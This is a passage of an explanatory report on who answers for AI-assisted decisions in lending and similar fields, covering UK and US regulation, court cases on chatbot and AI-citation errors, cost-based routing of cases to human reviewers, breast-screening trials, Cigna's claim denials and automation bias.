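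The Senior Managers Regime has no prescribed responsibility for AI, Addleshaw Goddard notes, so each firm has to decide which manager answers for it. With a credit model, the heads of lending, risk, technology and compliance could each claim the job or argue that it belongs to someone else. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, consulted on creating a prescribed responsibility for AI, according to Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI*. The Bank of England's *FS2/23* records that respondents to an earlier discussion paper thought existing governance and the regime were sufficient for AI.

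By January 2026 lawyers were less comfortable. *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) reported calls for the FCA to close gaps that could leave managers liable for AI failures. A firm can oppose a new duty and still want to know what the existing one requires. In the same month the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and who in a firm should answer for harm caused by AI.

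The FCA's board commissioned Sheldon Mills, an outgoing executive director, to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. The Mills Review appeared on 6 July 2026, according to HSF Kramer. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* summarises the five roles the review describes for the person. An *operator* uses AI as a tool, and a *collaborator* plans and acts with it. In the *consultant* role, AI recommends and the person decides. An *approver* authorises actions that AI has prepared or started, and an *observer* monitors results while AI acts within agreed limits. A loan officer reading a recommendation is in the consultant role, and a lender's straight-through decisions fall under the observer role.

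Mills found the existing framework sound and proposed no special rulebook for AI. But he warned that, as firms move towards the approver and observer levels, "evidencing accountability may become more complex". Firms and individuals would still answer for the outcomes, including those that depend on model behaviour outside their direct control. Freshfields (2026) reads much of the review as preparation for a time when customers and firms delegate to AI rather than just use its help. A senior manager's duty stays the same, but the manager sees fewer of the decisions it covers, so "reasonable steps" has to mean more testing and monitoring than it did when staff made each decision.

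The FCA answered the Committee on 19 October 2026. Its *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice, drawn from its supervision, its contact with industry and firms' experiments in its AI Lab. It covers the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to a Latham & Watkins briefing in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). Wraight (2026) reported in *Data Quality for AI Governance* that the FCA found governance lagging behind the spread of AI, with weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. The FCA also saw a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*).

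Unclear accountability is a striking finding in an industry where the law has required named senior managers for a decade. A firm can evidently know who answers for lending and still not know who answers for the model used in it. That confusion may expose firms to regulatory action. Lawyers expect supervision and enforcement to follow failings that the FCA detected at more than 200 companies, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) points out that the FCA does not accept a firm's inability to explain its model as an excuse for breaking the rules.

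David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained that the FCA's findings do little to clarify what it expects of firms (Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026)). The format supports his criticism. An example of good practice shows managers what the regulator liked, but not how much would have been enough, which a manager accused of failing to take reasonable steps needs to know. In the FCA's defence, what is reasonable depends on the firm, and a precise checklist might encourage managers to stop thinking once they had completed it. The industry is also divided. Some members of TheCityUK, a financial-services lobby group, wanted worked scenarios showing how the rules apply, while others wanted clarification only where there was evidence of a problem.

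On 24 November the FCA added a page of expectations for AI agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). It reminded firms that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reported. That establishes who is accountable, but a lender still has to work out for itself what its senior manager should do. The lender would be sensible to record those steps as the manager takes them, since the regulator will judge them after something has gone wrong.

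### The American gap

American bank regulators organise accountability around the model. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued SR 26-2, the guidance that describes effective challenge, to replace SR 11-7, which had shaped how banks manage their models since 2011. The new guidance recommends clear roles, with named individuals responsible for development, validation and monitoring, but it does not create a personal legal duty like the one British senior managers have.

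A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but the guidance does apply to other AI models and to traditional statistics. It therefore covers an American bank's credit-scoring model but not a language model that summarises the applicant's file for the loan officer, even if the officer reads only the summary. The agencies tell banks to rely on their own risk management and governance for the excluded tools.

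The exclusion has a technical justification. The guidance defines a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, and much of its advice on validation is to compare those estimates with what later happened. There is no obvious equivalent test for a summary. But the agencies have left banks without specific guidance on the tools they understand least.

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Even where it applies, a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, but the agencies can still act if poor management of models leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices.

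Britain's rules on model risk have a similar gap because, as Addleshaw Goddard notes, regulators wrote them before generative AI was in wide use. But a British senior manager's duty covers the business, whatever tools it uses. If a language model's summaries mislead a British lender's loan officers, a senior manager already had a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

### Approving each output or answering for the process

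*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, a Risk.net article, reported that in May 2026 officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board questioned whether a human in the loop is a good way to govern generative AI. They considered overseeing individual outputs inadequate and wanted firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would have done before they had the technology.

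There are good reasons for the officials' approach. A reviewer who sees one application at a time cannot tell if the model refuses people from one town twice as often as similar people elsewhere. The reviewer also cannot change the model, the rule that sends cases to review or the daily caseload. The approach is familiar too, since heads of lending have always answered for thousands of loans their staff approved. And the report about Cigna suggested that a signature on every file does not show that anybody read the files.

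One argument for having a person approve each output is that it protects the individual applicant. A process can perform very well on average and still refuse someone because the lender attached another person's debts to their file, and only somebody who reads the file is likely to notice. Holding someone accountable for the process also tends to happen too late to help the applicant. If a regulator fines the head of lending two years later, the applicant has still lost the house they were trying to buy. An approver can prevent that harm and can explain the decision because they considered the case. If people answer only for the process, "reasonable steps" may also come to mean a well-documented process, with committees and policies in order while the wrong refusals continue.

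The two sides are partly answering different questions. Someone has to answer for the process regardless of which decisions people approve, because straight-through decisions have no approver and approvers do not set their own working conditions. Approval is one control the process owner can choose, and it is often the right one for severe, irreversible errors that a reviewer can recognise. The officials' remarks are a good argument against relying on approval alone, but they do not show that a lender could safely drop it for decisions that risk such errors.

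The remaining dispute is about money and attention. An experienced underwriter who spends an hour approving routine files cannot use that hour to look for the pattern behind last month's errors. An owner who answers for the process has a reason to ask which use of the hour prevents more harm, but nobody does if the organisation assigns only approvers.

### The moral crumple zone

Approval without control can also be unfair to the approver. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this problem the "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators took much of the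 blame, although an indicator light had led them to believe that a valve was closed when it was stuck open.

Responsibility is often shared between the person and the organisation. In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed a woman who was crossing the road. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. But federal accident investigators criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the inattention that sets in when a machine nearly always works. The driver had some control and neglected her job, but Uber had designed a job that people predictably do badly. A lender that disciplines a reviewer for missing a bad refusal should ask whether the reviewer's job has the same flaw.

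Faas and colleagues tested how much control people need to *feel* responsible. Their 274 participants each watched ten 40-second videos from a simulated delivery drone. In every video something went wrong, and a sound signalled that the participant was now in charge. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out actions it had classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the participant's group. The system was always right in the first nine rounds. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure before rating their responsibility on a seven-point scale.

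Participants with one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and known less about the situation. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among the other three groups. Participants could always reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone.

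The same restriction made people better at the task. Participants with a single option, who had no real decision to make, chose correctly more often and faster than everyone else. Cutting the options from six to four or two brought no detectable gain. Faas and colleagues ask whether an organisation should require human oversight at all when only one option is left, since the person adds little to safety and cannot reasonably take responsibility.

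The tenth round may be the most worrying part for a lender. No option available to participants would have saved the drone, yet those with two or more options accepted more of the responsibility for the crash than those with one. A lender could therefore make its reviewers feel accountable by offering "approve" and "refer" buttons without giving them the evidence to choose between the two. Faas and colleagues call such options pseudo-choices and argue that they should not satisfy legal requirements for oversight.

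The participants were not trained overseers, and nobody suffered if a drone crashed, so professionals who could lose a licence might respond differently. It is also unclear whether the number of options changed how responsible people thought the AI was. Faas and colleagues state in their abstract that this did not differ between groups, but their results include a significant difference between people with one option and people with six. And the experiment measured how responsible people felt, which may have little to do with whom a manager, a customer or a court would blame.

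### Where courts have put the blame

Courts and tribunals have readily held someone responsible when AI produces false information. In 2022, just after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It wrongly told him he could claim the discount after travelling, and the airline refused to pay. Air Canada argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 it held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

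The sum was small and the ruling does not bind other courts, but its reasoning fits most organisations that let software deal with the public. No employee had approved the chatbot's answer, so there was no employee to blame, and the blame fell on the company that had deployed the chatbot.

When a professional signs AI-assisted work, courts hold the signer responsible for it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, a lawyer used ChatGPT for research and drafted a brief that cited court decisions which did not exist. He was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague signed the brief, but did not check the cases. The judge fined both lawyers and their firm $5,000, having found that they stood by the invented decisions after the other side questioned them. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but found that the lawyers had abandoned their duty to ensure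 that their filings were accurate.

The colleague who signed was effectively a reviewer. He could have looked up the citations, had time to do so, and was free to withhold his signature, so he was not in a moral crumple zone. A lender's reviewer with 40 seconds and no access to the applicant's file has none of those powers, but may leave the same signature.

In June 2025, England's High Court dealt with two cases involving false citations, and it addressed the leaders of the legal profession as well as the lawyers who sign documents. In one case, 18 of the 45 authorities put before the court did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on his client's research. The court referred lawyers in both cases to their professional regulators. It also told the people who run law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical and effective measures against such misuse of AI, and warned that in future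 cases it would ask whether they had done so.

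## Routing cases to reviewers and sizing the team

A reviewer can answer for a decision only if they had time to examine it, so a lender has to limit how many cases each reviewer gets. It must choose which recommendations need review and how many reviewers to employ. These choices constrain each other, because sending more cases to the same number of reviewers leaves less time for each case.

### When a review is worth its cost

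For each case, the lender can let the model's recommendation take effect or pay somebody to check it. If the recommendation has probability *p* of being wrong and an uncorrected error costs *H*, the expected cost without a review is *p* × *H*.

A review costs *c*, which is mostly wages. The reviewer catches a share *d* of the model's errors (the catch rate), so an expected cost of *p* × (1 − *d*) × *H* remains. Reviewers also make mistakes of their own. If they overturn a correct recommendation with probability *q*, at a cost of *H*′ each time, that adds (1 − *p*) × *q* × *H*′. A review is worthwhile when these three costs together come to less than *p* × *H*, which simplifies to

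*p* × *d* × *H* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *q* × *H*′.

The left side is the harm that the review can be expected to prevent. The right side is what the review costs, plus the harm it can be expected to cause. This is the same test that showed when a physician's review improves on an accurate model, with money added. (In that formula *c* stood for the catch rate. Here it is the cost of a review.)

Suppose that a missed model error and a wrong override each cost the lender $2,000, reviewers catch 75 per cent of the model's errors and overturn 2 per cent of its correct recommendations, and a review costs $15. The expected benefit of a review then equals its expected cost when *p*, the estimated chance of model error, is 55/1,540, or about 3.6 per cent. This is the *routing threshold*, and cases above it go to a reviewer. If *p* is 10 per cent, a review prevents $150 of expected losses and costs $51,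 including expected losses from wrong overrides. If *p* is 2 per cent, it prevents $30 and costs about $54. Below 2.6 per cent, reviews cause more expected losses than they prevent, even before counting the $15 each one costs.

These inputs are invented, and the threshold moves a good deal when they change.

| Change from the example | Routing threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6% |
| Either kind of error costs $200 | 12.3% |
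| Either kind of error costs $20,000 | 2.7% |
| Reviewers overturn 5 per cent of correct recommendations | 7.2% |
| A quick review costs $4.50 and catches 30 per cent of errors | 7.0% |

Making errors ten times as costly lowers the threshold by less than one percentage point, because wrong overrides also become ten times as costly. The quick review costs less than a third as much as the thorough one, but it is worth doing in fewer cases.

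The lender also has to decide whose losses to count. It may lose only $300 in profit by wrongly refusing a good applicant, while the applicant loses the loan and perhaps whatever depended on it. If the lender set *H* at $300 for declines and left *H*′ at $2,000, the threshold for reviewing a decline would rise to about 21 per cent, and most wrongly refused applicants would never reach a reviewer. The accountable owner should therefore set these values openly, with the board's agreement, and not leave them to whoever configures the software. The rule doesn't apply where the law or the lender's own sorting reserves a decision for a person. Those cases go to a reviewer whatever *p* is.

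The catch rate also varies by type of error. Reviewers will almost never catch a forged payslip that looks genuine in the file, so the lender would do better to phone the employer.

### Calibrating the model's confidence

The rule needs an estimate of *p*, which few models supply directly. A credit model usually estimates the chance that a borrower will default. A 30 per cent chance of default may be a sound reason to refuse a loan, but it does not mean that the refusal has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. A language model's answer can include a confidence figure, such as 95 per cent, but that figure is generated text like the rest of the answer.

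The lender therefore has to *calibrate* the model's confidence, which means adjusting it to match how often the model is right. It groups past cases with known correct answers by the model's reported confidence, then counts the errors in each group. Suppose the model reported 98 per cent confidence in a group of approvals, but 6 per cent of them were wrong. The lender should set *p* at 6 per cent for similar cases, which sends them to a reviewer. If it trusted the model's figure, it would set *p* at 2 per cent and skip the reviews. With the costs in the example, each skipped review would cost the lender about $37.

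This takes a lot of data. If a group of 1,000 past cases contains 30 errors, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 4 per cent, so the lender can't tell which side of the threshold the group is on. The lender never sees the outcomes of declined applications, so an experienced underwriter has to re-examine a sample of them in depth to determine the right decisions.

A model's confidence scores can be well calibrated without being useful for routing. If a model is wrong 4 per cent of the time and reports a 4 per cent chance of error on every application, its scores are perfectly calibrated, but the lender can't use them to decide which applications to review first. Routing by confidence works only when the model's errors are concentrated in the cases where its confidence is low.

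Researchers have found that language models' confidence is an unreliable guide to whether their answers are right. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) showed that the model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on a multiple-choice test before the final stages of training, but much less closely afterwards. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024), Xiong and colleagues asked several models to state their confidence. The models were overconfident, mostly giving figures between 80 and 100 per cent. Asking a model the same question several times and measuring how often its answers agreed helped somewhat, but every method performed poorly on questions that required professional knowledge. One possible cause of the overconfidence, suggested by Kalai and colleagues in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), is that most tests of language models give credit for a lucky guess and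 none for admitting uncertainty, so developers end up training models to guess.

Newer models have since replaced the ones these studies tested, so a lender can't assume that its own model has the same faults or is free of them. The lender has to test the version it uses on its own loan applications.

### Reviewer time as a limit

The routing rule can select more cases than the team has time to review. *Flow-by-Flow* states the limit as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of cases that need review in a period, *L* is the reviewer time each case needs at the required depth, and *C* is the review capacity. If *V* × *L* exceeds *C*, some cases go unreviewed or reviewers spend less time on each.

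A lender that is short of reviewers should rank its cases by the expected benefit of a review per minute, and review them in that order until the day's time runs out. The last case reviewed will then have a chance of error above the 3.6 per cent threshold. If that chance stays well above the threshold month after month, another reviewer would prevent more harm than their wages cost. If reviewers regularly finish every case above the threshold with time to spare, the lender could give them longer on each case or employ fewer of them.

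Capacity should include only the hours people have for reviewing. If staff are absent on 15 per cent of working days, the lender has to employ 12 reviewers to have ten at work on a typical day. It also needs some spare capacity, because a team whose average workload equals its capacity will build up a backlog in a busy week and have no time to clear it.

*Flow-by-Flow* recommends capping the time reviewers spend on cases in each period and carrying unfinished cases over to the next. To set the cap, an organisation would plot past error rates against daily workload and stay safely below the point where errors begin to rise. The cap protects the quality of review, but the backlog can still grow, and applicants then wait longer. A growing backlog at least alerts managers to the problem. They can then hire, accept fewer applications or raise the routing threshold, and the accountable owner can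 answer for the choice.

Hiring may not be enough if the work keeps growing. *Flow-by-Flow* proves that if the review load grows by a constant percentage each year while capacity grows by a constant amount, the load eventually exceeds capacity, however much spare capacity there was at the start. If the load grows by 30 per cent a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling the number of reviewers postpones that moment by only 2.6 years. Slowing the growth of the load helps far more, because halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time remaining.

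This result is theoretical. The growth rates are assumptions, and nobody has fitted the model to a real institution's records. The model is meant for institutions that anyone can send work to, such as patent offices and courts. It excludes, for example, a hospital that controls its caseload and has a fixed medical staff who use AI to diagnose patients. A lender falls between the two. Anyone can apply for a loan, and software makes applying easier, but the lender chooses how many applications go to review.

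There is better evidence on how having less time affects reviewers. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) followed individual examiners at the United States Patent and Trademark Office through their careers, using data on more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. Examiners spend an average of only 19 hours on an application, and each promotion to a higher pay grade cuts the allotted time by 10 to 15 per cent. Some other promotions and pay rises leave the time unchanged, and supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so the study could separate the effect of having less time from the effects of experience and of easier cases.

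Examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long to prepare. Over the full range of promotions, the allotted time fell by roughly half and the grant rate rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. The extra patents appeared weaker, because their inventors were less likely to obtain matching patents from the European and Japanese offices, which apply similar standards but spend more on each application.

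Hurried examiners erred towards granting patents because American law requires them to grant a patent unless they can state grounds for refusing it. An examiner who runs out of time to find those grounds has to grant the patent. A lender creates the same bias if it makes overriding the AI system harder than agreeing with it. However, the patent examiners were not checking an AI system's work, and the study doesn't show how many errors a lender's reviewers would catch in 12 minutes or in four.

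### A lender with ten reviewers

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 personal loan applications a day. Its model recommends approving 800 and declining 200. Of the 1,000 recommendations, 40 are wrong, meaning that an experienced underwriter with the full file and unlimited time would have decided differently.

The lender has ten reviewers at work, each with six hours a day for reviewing. That gives it 3,600 minutes a day, enough for 300 reviews of 12 minutes each. Reviewers get all 200 recommended declines, because the lender has decided that a person must examine every refusal. The other 100 reviews go to the approvals with the lowest calibrated confidence. These 300 applications contain 28 of the 40 errors.

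With a catch rate of 75 per cent, the reviewers correct 21 of the 28 errors and miss seven. Another 12 errors are among the 700 approvals that nobody examines. The reviewers also overturn 2 per cent of the 272 correct recommendations they see, which introduces about five new errors. The lender ends the day with 24 wrong decisions.

If the same ten reviewers look at every application, they have 3.6 minutes for each. If their catch rate falls to 30 per cent, they correct 12 errors, miss 28 and introduce about 19 new ones. The lender then makes about 47 wrong decisions, compared with 40 if it had used the model alone.

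| | Model alone | 300 reviews of 12 minutes | 1,000 reviews of 3.6 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model errors that reviewers correct | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| Model errors that reviewers miss | 0 | 7 | 28 |
| Model errors nobody reviews | 40 | 12 | 0 |
| New errors from wrong overrides | 0 | 5 | 19 |
| **Wrong decisions** | **40** | **24** | **47** |

The lender in this example is invented. A real lender could look up its own numbers of applications, reviewers and minutes, but it would have to measure four figures that are assumed here: the 28 errors in the reviewed group, the two catch rates, and the 2 per cent rate of wrong overrides. The 30 per cent catch rate is the least certain. The patent study supports the idea that less time means worse review, but not that particular figure.

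The comparison doesn't depend heavily on it, though. Hurried reviewers would need to catch 48 per cent of the errors for universal review to match the model alone, and 87 per cent for it to match selective review. The lender might also have assumed too many wrong overrides, since hurried reviewers may simply accept the model's recommendations. But even if they never overturned a correct recommendation, they would still miss 28 errors, which is more than the 24 wrong decisions under selective review.

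Hiring enough people to examine every case properly would not fix this either. At 12 minutes each, 1,000 reviews take 200 hours and need 34 reviewers. With the catch rate back at 75 per cent, they would miss ten errors and introduce 19. The resulting 29 wrong decisions are still more than selective routing produces with ten reviewers. The 700 approvals that selective routing leaves unreviewed have an average error rate of only 1.7 per cent, so reviewing them all creates more errors than it removes. A few may have a chance of error above the threshold and deserve a review, but most don't.

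Much of the benefit comes from choosing the right cases. If the lender picked its 300 applications at random, they would contain about 12 errors, and the lender would still make about 37 wrong decisions a day. Selective review reduces wrong decisions from 40 to 24 a day. At $2,000 an error, that saves $32,000 a day, while the reviewers' time costs $4,500.

The lender also has to revise this arrangement as the business grows. If applications rise by a fifth and the rules stay the same, it will need 360 reviews a day and 12 reviewers at work. If it keeps ten reviewers, it has to decide which 60 reviews to drop each day. If it leaves that decision to the reviewers, they will probably spend ten minutes on each application instead of 12, without anyone having approved the change.

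### What happened in breast screening

Breast screening provides good field evidence on routing because programmes follow very large numbers of women and later learn about many cancers they missed. In many programmes, two radiologists independently read every mammogram. Most mammograms show no sign of cancer, so the second reading takes up much of radiologists' scarce time to find a few more cases.

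In the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), at least one radiologist read every examination, and a risk score from software determined whether a second did too. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

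This kind of routing can save a lot of work. If a programme sends one examination in ten to a second reader, it needs an average of 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, a reduction of 45 per cent. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the MASAI radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent. The radiologists also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 under standard double reading.

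Finding more cancers could simply mean finding more harmless ones, so the trial's main measure was *interval cancers*. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last one. They are the closest available count of screening errors that nobody caught in time. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results for almost 106,000 women randomly assigned to one of the two methods.

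There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI support and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, as the data are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of less than 20 per cent, so the trial met its target. This showed that screening with AI support was not appreciably worse, but did not establish that it prevents interval cancers. Screening detected 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI support and 73.8 per cent without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women.

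These are strong results for a routing system that nearly halves the work. But they don't show how much of the benefit came from the routing, because the radiologists in the AI group also used the software to help detect cancers. A lender that copied only the routing might see less improvement.

A woman with a low score may still have cancer. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one model on past mammograms. Both gave the top score to only about 45 per cent of the examinations that preceded an interval cancer, so under the MASAI rule a single radiologist would have read the rest. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the older version to 87.1 per cent. An organisation that updates its model therefore has to recalibrate, because the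 same score may no longer indicate the same risk.

The German PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), examined a different kind of routing in ordinary practice. It followed about 462,000 women at 12 screening sites, where 119 radiologists could choose whether to use the software. Two radiologists still read every examination. The software labelled the least suspicious examinations "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious examinations to be clear, a "safety net" alert prompted them to look again at a marked area. The software offered no prediction for the examinations in between.

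When at least one of the two radiologists used the software, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 when neither did, and called back slightly fewer women for further tests. The safety net alerted radiologists in 2,233 examinations. They changed their assessment in 1,077 of these, and 204 of those women proved to have cancer. The labels also affected how long radiologists spent on each examination, with an average of 39 seconds for those labelled normal and 67 seconds for the others.

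Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations labelled normal. The reading workload would have fallen by 56.7 per cent, and the detection rate would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than without AI. But screening would have missed the cancers that radiologists found in 20 women whose examinations the software had labelled normal.

The study's figures allow a rough estimate of the radiologist time needed to find those women. The AI group included about 155,000 examinations labelled normal. At 39 seconds each, reading every one once would take almost 1,700 hours, or about 84 hours for each of the 20 cancers. A health service might decide that finding one cancer is worth 84 hours, or that radiologists could save more lives by using that time elsewhere. Either decision requires a value for *H*, which can't be derived from calibration.

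The automated arrangement remains hypothetical, and the PRAIM results are weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide. Some radiologists tended to use the AI software for examinations it had already labelled normal and to switch to other software for the harder ones. The two groups of women therefore differed from the start, so the researchers had to change their planned analysis and correct for the difference statistically. Their checks supported the correction. The research team also included staff of Vara, which makes the software, and the study had not yet followed the women long enough to count interval cancers.

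### Claim denials at 1.2 seconds each

Cigna's claims process, mentioned earlier for its 1.2-second reviews, is called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". For each test or treatment, the company lists the diagnoses for which it considers it necessary. When a doctor's bill arrives, software compares the diagnosis code with the list and flags any claim that doesn't match. ProPublica reported that Cigna's medical directors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor told its reporters that signing 50 at a time took only 10 seconds.

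Judged by the capacity condition, this is far from a review. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time. At the invented lender's 12 minutes each, they would take 60,000 hours, or about 250 reviewers working for two months. According to ProPublica, one medical director refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, and the company sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, said that having doctors review each refusal individually would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more doctors.

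Cigna (2023) called the report inaccurate. It said PxDx was simple code-matching software, not AI or an algorithm, and helped doctors get paid faster. In a fuller statement, Cigna said the process covered only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, ran after treatment, and paid 94 per cent of the claims automatically. Doctors could resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code, and those in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for it. Cigna also said its medical directors did review the claims whose codes didn't match, and had no incentive to refuse them.

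Parts of this reply are persuasive. Refusing to pay for a completed vitamin D test does much less harm than refusing an operation, and an insurer can reasonably pay matching claims without a doctor's review. Whether the software counts as AI makes little difference to the patient. But the complaint was about the refusals, so the high share of automatic payments doesn't rebut it. If 300,000 refusals made up the remaining 6 per cent, the process would have handled about five million claims in two months, so both sides' figures could be correct. The two sides mainly disagree about what the medical directors did before they signed, and Cigna declined to give ProPublica further details.

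Cigna also had little means of discovering its mistakes. In one internal document, it estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed when Cigna refused to cover his $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, partly because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test, which had found a deficiency. The overall error rate cannot be estimated from one case. To estimate it, an insurer would have to examine a sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

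Patients sued Cigna, whose policies promised that a medical director would make the decision. In March 2025, a federal judge in California rejected Cigna's argument that an algorithm could make it "so long as a medical director pushes the button", because this conflicted with the policies' plain language (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). He also noted that if doctors spent 1.2 seconds on a request, as the patients alleged, they could not even oversee the algorithm.

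At that stage the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations about the process were true, so he made no finding about what Cigna's doctors did. He dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits. He also held that three of the patients could not challenge PxDx, because Cigna had produced evidence that the system did not process their claims and they had offered no evidence to the contrary. In August 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence. Their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed a timetable under which arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action would run until March 2027.

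Cigna has a partial defence under the routing rule. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a refusal in the usual way, through a nurse and then a medical director, could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests, so individual review of such claims may well not be worth the money. But an insurer can then pay the small claims without review, as Cigna had previously done with many of them. It could also let software refuse them, where the law and the policy allow it, and record the refusals as straight-through decisions. The accountable owner would then answer for the refusals, and there would be no doctor's signature to suggest that somebody had examined the claims.

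## Designing the review so that people catch errors

The example assumes, without evidence, that the invented lender's reviewers catch 75 per cent of the errors in the files they review. A reviewer can find many of the mistakes in a loan file in twelve minutes, but one who sees the model's answer first may spend most of that time finding reasons to agree with it.

### How automation bias works

Suppose a reviewer opens an application and reads "Decline: unstable income" at the top. She will probably start from the decline and ask whether anything in the file is strong enough to change it. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it also affects how she searches. If the second page shows a month without wages, which fits the recommendation, she has little reason to read on to the employer's letter about parental leave. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight from the European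 Data Protection Supervisor, cites aviation research on the same habit. Once people accept a computer's solution as correct, they tend to disregard contrary information or not look for it, especially when time is short.

Reviewers also become less vigilant when errors are rare. The lender's model is right 96 times in 100, so a reviewer who agreed with everything would seldom be wrong. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out the irony that an organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check the machine. Selective routing helps a little, because the 300 applications that reach the lender's reviewers contain 28 errors, or about one in 11, compared with one in 25 across all applications.

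The clearest estimate of automation bias in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

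These percentages don't carry over to practice, because the suggestions came from the researchers rather than a real product, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep a tool that was wrong in 30 per cent of cases. But experience only partly protected the radiologists, so a lender can't solve the problem by hiring experienced reviewers. A better model may not solve it either. In Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's 2022 experiment *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, recruiters with a more accurate AI tool put in less effort and judged job applications less accurately than recruiters with a weaker one. The D^3 Institute at Harvard attributes this to over-reliance.

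Reviewers can also give an AI's predictions too little weight, as 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays did in an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, described in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026). Training that only taught reviewers to distrust the model would make this error more common.

### How good reviewers' overrides are

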